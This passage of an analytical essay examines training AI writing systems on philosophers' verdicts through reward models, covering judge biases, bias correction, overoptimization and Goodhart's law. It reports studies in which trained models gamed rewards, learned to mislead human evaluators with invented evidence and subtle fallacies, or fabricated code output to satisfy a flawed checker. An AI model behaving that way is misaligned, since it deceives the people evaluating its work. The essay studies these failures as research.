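Hedging could raise or lower an answer's score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Philosophers may instead prefer hedged answers, since they learn to qualify their claims to avoid counterexamples, but this is a conjecture. Training an existing reward model on philosophers'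 preferences might therefore replace a penalty for hedging with a bonus for it, and neither would depend much on whether the uncertainty was justified.

There is less evidence that philosophers reward essays for citing currently popular authors. The main reason to suspect they do is that reviewers in other fields agree more about whether a paper covers earlier work than about its originality or importance. A reward model learns most easily what judges agree on, so an essay on personal identity that discusses Derek Parfit could get a higher score than one that makes the same points without mentioning him. Some of that difference would be fair, because philosophers should know the literature, but the reward model might give the same bonus for a mention that adds nothing.

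Judges probably also favour their own school's starting assumptions. In experiments described earlier, philosophers of religion rated arguments for their own side more favourably. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found a similar effect among authors who rated reviews of their own papers. In 418 pairs of reviews with similar lengths and similar ratings from other people, authors rated the review that recommended acceptance an average of 1.4 points higher on a 7-point scale than the one that recommended rejection. Authors have more at stake than a paid annotator, but a philosopher judging an essay that rejects her life's work is in a similar position. The size of the effect among philosophers comparing AI essays is unknown.

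### Correcting a known bias

Once the developer knows that a feature is misleading, she can try to remove its influence. Bharadwaj and colleagues created extra training pairs by adding jargon, padding or another unwanted feature to an answer that people had rejected. After further training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with human judges 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 17 percentage points for jargon but rose slightly for list formatting and for flattery of the user.

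Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a bias towards length, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing a model's internal activity on long and short versions of the same answers, then removing the part that differed. The same method worked for hedging, but not well for flattery or for the models' tendency to favour or penalise the writing style of particular AI systems. A philosophical school's writing style may also be difficult to correct for, because it is hard to separate from the school's ideas.

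*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one bias can lead training to exploit another. It also describes an earlier study in which attempts to remove length bias more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people had good reason to prefer the longer answer. Philosophy has many such questions. A reply to Epicurus, for example, may need several pages.

Using a rubric instead of preferences might not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes another study in which 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that credited an answer for including something, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

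All these corrections require the developer to decide which features reflect fashion. Few people would defend padding, but a Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about whether an essay that starts from human dignity begins well or assumes what it should prove.

### Models that predict what researchers value

Some researchers have trained models on the judgments of whole scientific communities, which provide far more data than paid annotators. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The researchers trained a model to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and dates.

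They tested the model on several kinds of pairs, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Someone who guessed at random would score 25%. These are the results for their best model:

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
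| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The model also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher and on pairs about very similar topics, so it can't have relied only on famous names or popular subjects. Tong and colleagues conclude that it learned part of what they call scientific taste, and they mention Hume's view that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste.

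But Hume required those judges to be free of prejudice, and these results can't show whether researchers are. If machine learning researchers overrate papers with impressive mathematics, such papers may get both more citations and better reviews, and a model that predicts one will also predict the other. The results are good evidence that a community has stable preferences that a model can learn. A developer could expect the same of philosophers, whether or not their preferences reflect quality.

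Other models also predict citations well. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), a reward model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with how highly cited papers were. *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to review papers and rewards it for ratings that match later citations instead of other reviewers' opinions. About 50 citations are enough for the top rating of 10. Using citations avoids copying the mistakes of a few referees, but the model learns the preferences of everyone who later wrote on the subject instead. In philosophy it would also penalise good papers on topics that few people work on.

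Acceptance decisions are a weaker target. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers, a model that rejected every paper would have matched the first committee's decisions as often as the second committee did. Developers who report how accurately an AI reviewer predicts acceptance should therefore also report the accuracy of always predicting rejection.

Predicting a paper's reception is also different from judging its content. Kim and colleagues used their scientists' ratings to test whether AI models could tell which criticisms of a paper were correct, important and supported by evidence. The best of three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 50.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. We can't compare this score directly with the accuracy figures for citations, but developers shouldn't assume that a model that predicts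 citations well will also judge arguments well.

### Testing for fashion

Philosophers' explanations of their choices may be an unreliable guide to what they are rewarding. Wu asked 50 online annotators to choose between AI answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many praised features of the answer they had rejected. Philosophers might notice more often, especially with essays on their own subject, but the developer would do better to test how their verdicts change as the essays vary than to rely on their explanations.

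She could use these tests:

| Test | Result that suggests fashion | Result that suggests something more general |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one school's verdicts, test on another's | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Accuracy stays nearly as high |
| Train on one decade's verdicts, test on the next | Accuracy falls steadily over time | Accuracy stays stable |
| Change only the style or the names cited | Scores change | Scores stay the same |

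In the first test, philosophers from both schools should judge the same pairs of essays, since otherwise the schools' usual topics could explain the result. If the reward model matches new verdicts from the school it was trained on 75% of the time, but the other school's only 60% of the time, some of what it learned is probably specific to the first school. If it matched the other school less than half the time, the two schools would be rewarding opposite features. Even if it matched both schools' verdicts very well, the schools could share a mistaken preference.

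Tong and colleagues ran a version of this test across sciences. When they trained a model only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. Training on all the fields gave a much higher accuracy in physics, 81.2%. Some of the preferences the model learned from computer science therefore applied across fields, but it needed physics data to learn what physicists cite.

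The decade test is harder to interpret. A reward model trained on philosophers' verdicts from 2010 might do badly today because fashions have changed, or because philosophers have since found better arguments. The developer could ask today's philosophers to explain the cases where their verdicts differ from the model's, and check whether they can point to an objection that nobody knew about in 2010. Stable results wouldn't rule out fashion, because a fashion can last for generations. Tong and colleagues' model did as well on papers from 2025 as on earlier ones, but few fashions disappear within a year.

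The third test gives the clearest evidence, because the argument stays the same. The developer could replace technical terms with plain equivalents, or attribute an argument to an unknown graduate student instead of a famous philosopher. Another philosopher should check that the new version is equally precise. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer twice, once to add a feature and once to remove it, so that both versions contained any other changes the rewriting introduced. If the developer changed only names, she could swap them by hand.

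None of these studies tested philosophers. The ratings by Cooper and colleagues are the closest philosophical data, but they can't support the first test because one person gave most of them. The third test would be the easiest to run on philosophy. The developer could randomly assign each philosopher a version of an essay, with or without a famous name, to compare with the same rival essay. If the name raised the essay's share of wins from 50% to 60%, 400 verdicts on each version would make chance an unlikely explanation.

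She could also give both versions to the reward model, which takes almost no effort. If the name changed the reward model's score but not the philosophers' verdicts, the model would have picked up a misleading pattern in the data, and extra training pairs might correct it. If the name changed both, the bias would come from the philosophers, and collecting more of their verdicts would reinforce it.

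## What happens when a system is trained hard on the learned score

Once the developer has a reward model, she can have the system write many essays on a question and keep the one with the highest score, or she can use the scores to train the system itself. The more she optimizes for the score, the more it matters whether the very highest scores go to the best philosophy. If they don't, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization.

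### Choosing the best of 100 essays

Suppose 20% of the variance in one philosopher's scores comes from quality, 14% from fashion that all the judges share, and 66% from noise. The first two parts are the same for every judge, so any two judges' scores correlate at 0.34, the average for journal referees. The split between quality and fashion is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one.

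If the developer averages scores from very many philosophers, the noise disappears, and quality accounts for 20/34 of the remaining variance, or 59%. The average score's correlation with quality is the square root of that, 0.77. Let's assume the reward model reproduces this average perfectly.

The system now writes 100 essays on whether death is bad for the person who dies, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and fashion are independent and both follow a bell curve, a perfect judge would pick an essay 2.51 standard deviations better than the average one. The reward model picks one that is 1.92 standard deviations better, which is 77% of the possible gain. Choosing by a single philosopher's scores would achieve only 45%. The reward model's choice is also 1.61 standard deviations more fashionable than the average essay, but the developer may think the gain in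 quality is worth it.

The share stays at 77% however many essays the system writes, so in this model quality keeps improving no matter how hard she selects. Real reward models sometimes behave similarly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compares selection by a reward model to picking the best of many normally distributed draws, and finds that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of verdicts. If the gain is proportional to that square root, raising the number of verdicts from 10,000 to a million would increase it by only about 22%. The trend held even when random noise had reversed 33.6% of the verdicts.

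### When fashion is easy to produce or has large extremes

The 77% figure assumes that quality and fashion vary as much in the system's essays as in the essays used to measure the judges. But a system can probably change its vocabulary much more easily than it can think of a better argument. If the standard deviation of fashion is three times as large in the system's essays, and that of quality is unchanged, quality accounts for only 14% of the variance in the score. Choosing the best of 100 essays then achieves 37% of the possible gain.

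Quality can even fall if more fashionable essays tend to be worse, for example because every paragraph about recent literature leaves less room for the argument. Suppose quality and fashion also have a correlation of −0.5 in the system's essays. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 essays would then be about 0.3 standard deviations worse than one picked at random.

Rare extremes cause a different problem. Suppose one essay in a thousand contains a trick that impresses the judges enormously but has nothing to do with quality, and that tricks vary so much in strength that the strongest always wins. This table shows how much better than average the chosen essay is, in standard deviations of quality:

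| Essays to choose from | Perfect judge | Reward model, no tricks | Reward model, rare tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.49 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.95 | 0.00 |

The developer would hardly notice the tricks with ten essays, but with 10,000 she almost always gets an essay that contains a trick and is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers usually penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, to limit the damage from a faulty reward. If the errors in the reward are independent of quality and large ones are very rare, as on a bell curve, the developer can relax the penalty and quality will keep growing. If large errors are more common than that, a system can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the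 penalty while being no better than it was at the start.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which optimizing the measure too hard is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on how common very large errors are.

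Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two publicly available reward models looked roughly normally distributed, which is mildly reassuring. But they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Some automated judges also make large errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes language-model judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. A reward model trained on philosophers' verdicts might make similar mistakes, even though no philosopher would approve such an answer.

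### Evidence that scores and quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As they optimized harder, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

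When they selected the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score closely followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d is α/2β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was less steep, and more verdicts also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 verdicts, the reward models did little better than chance.

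In philosophy, the gold score corresponds to philosophers' verdicts, not to quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore came from the smaller models' mistakes about the judges. The researchers point out that the judges' own mistakes are another source of overoptimization, one that their experiment could not capture. A developer who trained on philosophers' verdicts would face both the model's mistakes about the philosophers and the philosophers' own mistakes.

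The developer could periodically retrain the reward model on fresh verdicts about the system's latest essays. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should delay the decline but would not stop selection from favouring noise along with quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but with smaller benefits each time. Retraining would not remove the influence of fashion either, because the philosophers' fresh verdicts would also reflect it. Training directly on the verdicts, without a reward model, would not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization there too, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

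In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people evaluate a small language model's work. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training described here.) In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, the model wrote computer programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each one.

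Evaluators approved the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the first task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to quote selectively or invent evidence, and to give consistent arguments with subtle fallacies. Philosophers with a week would catch more of this than evaluators with three minutes, but careful verdicts in the training data did not prevent the problem. The reward model in that version was trained on judgments that people had made without a time limit.

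The language models in that study are now old, but similar results still appear. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a study in which a system trained against an AI judge made its wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate. Judges from other developers' model families could also accept these wrong answers, so a second judge's approval would have been weak evidence that an answer was correct.

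### Random errors and errors a system can learn to trigger

Recent experiments have mostly used mathematics and programming, where researchers can add errors to a reliable reward and measure the damage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow training, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found. They can still lower the system's final performance if the developer stops training early. Errors that a system can learn to trigger do much more harm.

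Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimals. When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the results:

| Checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
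| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the same undeserved reward. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly still did the sum properly, but it stopped improving once nearly every answer earned the reward. With "python", it began to write what looked like computer code and then made up the output.

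Fashions in philosophy may differ in the same way. A system rewarded for numbering its premises can still argue well, but one rewarded for elaborate formal models may produce impressive formulas where it should have examined an assumption. A developer could not distinguish these cases by measuring only how often the judges' preference misleads them. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model later learned to produce more of the wrong answers it accepted.

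Wrong verdicts can also do lasting harm when they match mistakes the system already makes. Earlier researchers had reported that a model learned mathematics almost as well from answer keys that were entirely wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one such set and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. When they trained the model on the rest, it did 8–10% worse than one trained on correct answers, and methods designed to correct for random errors didn't help. The wrong answers had come from the model itself, so training rewarded it for repeating them.

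Philosophers' shared errors could have a similar effect. Language models are trained on philosophers' books and papers, which contain those errors, so the models probably already tend to make them. Training them further on philosophers' verdicts might then reward those mistakes.

However, errors with a pattern can be less harmful than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI judge gave the wrong preference 45.8% of the time on a pole-balancing task. The system still learned the task because the judge was right about most of the situations that mattered. When the same proportion of errors was random, the system failed completely. Philosophers' shared errors might be harmless if they only affected choices between equally good essays.

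A medical study in Gupta and Joshi's survey is closer to philosophy because it used open-ended answers and a rubric. A strong AI judge applied the rubric reliably throughout training, but judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of questions. The fault seems to have been in the rubric, which a more accurate judge could not correct.

### When training works without any information

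Even a real improvement may not show that the judges taught the system anything. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often wrote code while reasoning, which happened to help it solve the problems. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to improve other model families.

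Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training led the model to retrieve memorised answers, and Gupta and Joshi report that it could complete 54.6% of the test's problems after seeing the first 60% of each. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that memorisation can't fully explain the result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), early versions of a model barely improved with either correct or random rewards, but some later versions reached high accuracy even with random ones. That is weak evidence that random rewards can bring out knowledge a model already has.

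A developer should therefore train a second copy of the system on the same essays with the philosophers' verdicts shuffled. If philosophers like both copies' essays equally, the real verdicts contributed nothing beyond the effect of training.

### Human philosophers learned from such judgments too

The main argument for using philosophers' judgments is that philosophers learned from such judgments too. Teachers marked their essays, supervisors criticised their drafts and referees rejected their papers, and all these judges were influenced by fashion. Some of the people they trained still had important insights. David Lewis, one of the most influential philosophers of the late twentieth century, wrote his doctorate at Harvard under Quine. His book based on it, *Convention* (1969), defended the idea that some statements are true because of what they mean, which Quine had attacked, and Quine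 wrote the foreword.

Lewis's case shows that insight is possible under a biased judge, but not that the judge's verdicts produced it. We also rarely hear about students who dropped a good idea after a bad mark.

Students are also under much less pressure from any one judge's score. A student who writes ten drafts and submits the one her supervisor would like best is in the first row of the table of tricks, where the tricks make almost no difference. A training run can score millions of essays, which puts it beyond the last row. A supervisor will also get tired of a mannerism she sees in every draft, while a reward model gives it the same bonus until someone retrains it. The profession as a whole is highly selective, and *Ethics*, for example, accepted 2% of its submissions. But an author rejected by one journal can try others with different referees, so no single score decides which ideas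 survive.

A student can also judge whether criticism is correct. If her supervisor says that she assumed what she needed to prove in her reply to Epicurus, she can check, and may conclude that the supervisor misread her. A score comes without reasons that the system could check, and training moves the system towards higher scores whether or not they are justified.

A defender could reply that modern AI systems reason before they answer and have read far more philosophy than any student. If random rewards can bring out mathematical skill, philosophers' verdicts might bring out philosophical skill even if the verdicts don't convey that skill themselves. I think this is the most promising form of the argument, but it depends on which habits the system already has. Qwen's habit of writing code helped it with mathematics. In philosophy, the system's strongest habit might be writing smooth summaries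 of the literature, and training could easily strengthen that habit instead of philosophical skill.

The largest difference between a student and a trained system may be in dissent. A student can write what her supervisor wants, keep her own view, and publish it ten years later. Training makes a system less likely to write any kind of essay that scores low, and the system has no private place to keep the ideas in those essays. Students also learn from different teachers, so a bad idea that one department rewards may not spread to the others, whereas all copies of a trained system have the same training. A developer could imitate this variety by training several systems on different schools' verdicts and having them criticise one another's essays.

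Human education is therefore better evidence for moderate training, with reasons and varied judges, than for heavy training on one score.

### Using the same judgments less ambitiously

Philosophers could instead veto essays that contain a clear error, such as an invalid inference or a misquotation, while the developer gives no extra reward for essays they especially like. Suppose the developer discards the lower-scoring half of the essays. In the original model, this raises average quality by 0.61 standard deviations, about a third of the gain from choosing the best of 100. But a trick that appeared in one essay in 1,000 now appears in only one in 500, whereas harder selection could make it appear in nearly all of them.

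A veto that targets specific errors would be safer still, because a second philosopher can check each alleged error. It would sometimes reject good essays, but Egashira and colleagues found that even systematic wrong rejections mostly delayed training. Such rejections can still have odd effects. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, for example, a model learned to answer in Chinese. If philosophers vetoed every essay in the style of Derrida, the system would learn to avoid that style, even in good essays. And if the developer trains against the veto for long enough, the system may learn to hide its errors, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

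The developer could also keep philosophers' judgments out of training and use them only as a test, asking a panel to compare the system's essays with those of earlier versions. Because the system has never trained on the panel's verdicts, it has had no chance to learn that panel's weaknesses. This protection weakens if she uses the results to choose which version to release. Picking the better of two versions is very mild selection, but testing 100 versions and releasing the winner is best-of-100 selection again.

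The test panel should also come from a different school than whoever supplied the training data. The developer should run the test throughout training, since Gupta and Joshi recommend tracking a more accurate measure alongside the reward. Switching to that measure only occasionally may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments, using the correct checker on every tenth step got a stalled model improving again, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

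A third possibility is to keep the disagreement. The developer could train a model to predict how different philosophers would judge an essay, rather than just which essay most of them would prefer. It might predict, for example, that 60% would prefer essay A, including most compatibilists but few libertarians. Such a model could help a user see which philosophers would object to an argument and why, without presenting the question as settled.

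Predicting each school's ratings separately keeps information that an average discards, but it can't reveal errors that all philosophers share. If the developer uses the predictions to train a system that writes essays, she still has to combine them into a single reward. She might reward essays that at least one school rates very highly, so that disapproval from the other schools wouldn't lower the reward for bold work. But the system would then need to impress only the school that was easiest to fool.

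### When AI-written philosophy changes the judges

All of these uses assume that philosophers' standards stay the same while the system trains, but reading its essays may change those standards. If most of the essays philosophers see have numbered premises and answer five objections in order, an essay without these features may start to look careless. Or philosophers could start to mark down anything that sounds like AI. Aouad and colleagues assure readers in a footnote that humans produced all the dashes in their paper, presumably because many people now take dashes as a sign of AI writing.

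In both cases, the developer's next round of measurements partly reflects her own system's effect on the judges. Suppose philosophers get used to AI-written essays, and the variance that shared fashion contributes to their scores doubles from 14 to 28, while quality still contributes 20 and noise 66. Quality's share of the variance in the average score falls from 59% to 42%, and choosing the best of 100 essays now achieves 65% of the possible gain instead of 77%. Yet the agreement between two judges rises from 0.34 to 0.42, so the scores appear to have improved.

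Retraining the reward model would make this worse, because the new verdicts would reflect the stronger fashion. If students also learn philosophy from AI tutors that all favour the same kind of argument, departments may produce fewer people who disagree with it, and the developer will find it harder to assemble a varied panel.

Some changes in philosophers' standards would be improvements. An AI might think of an objection that nobody had noticed, and philosophers would be right to mark down essays that ignore it. To tell improvements like this from other changes, the developer could set aside a few hundred essays that people wrote before AI-written philosophy was common, and have new judges score them every few years. If the scores change, she can ask the judges for their reasons. "This argument fails because of an objection we now know about" would be a good reason, but "this isn't how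 people write philosophy any more" would suggest that the judges had learned the system's habits.
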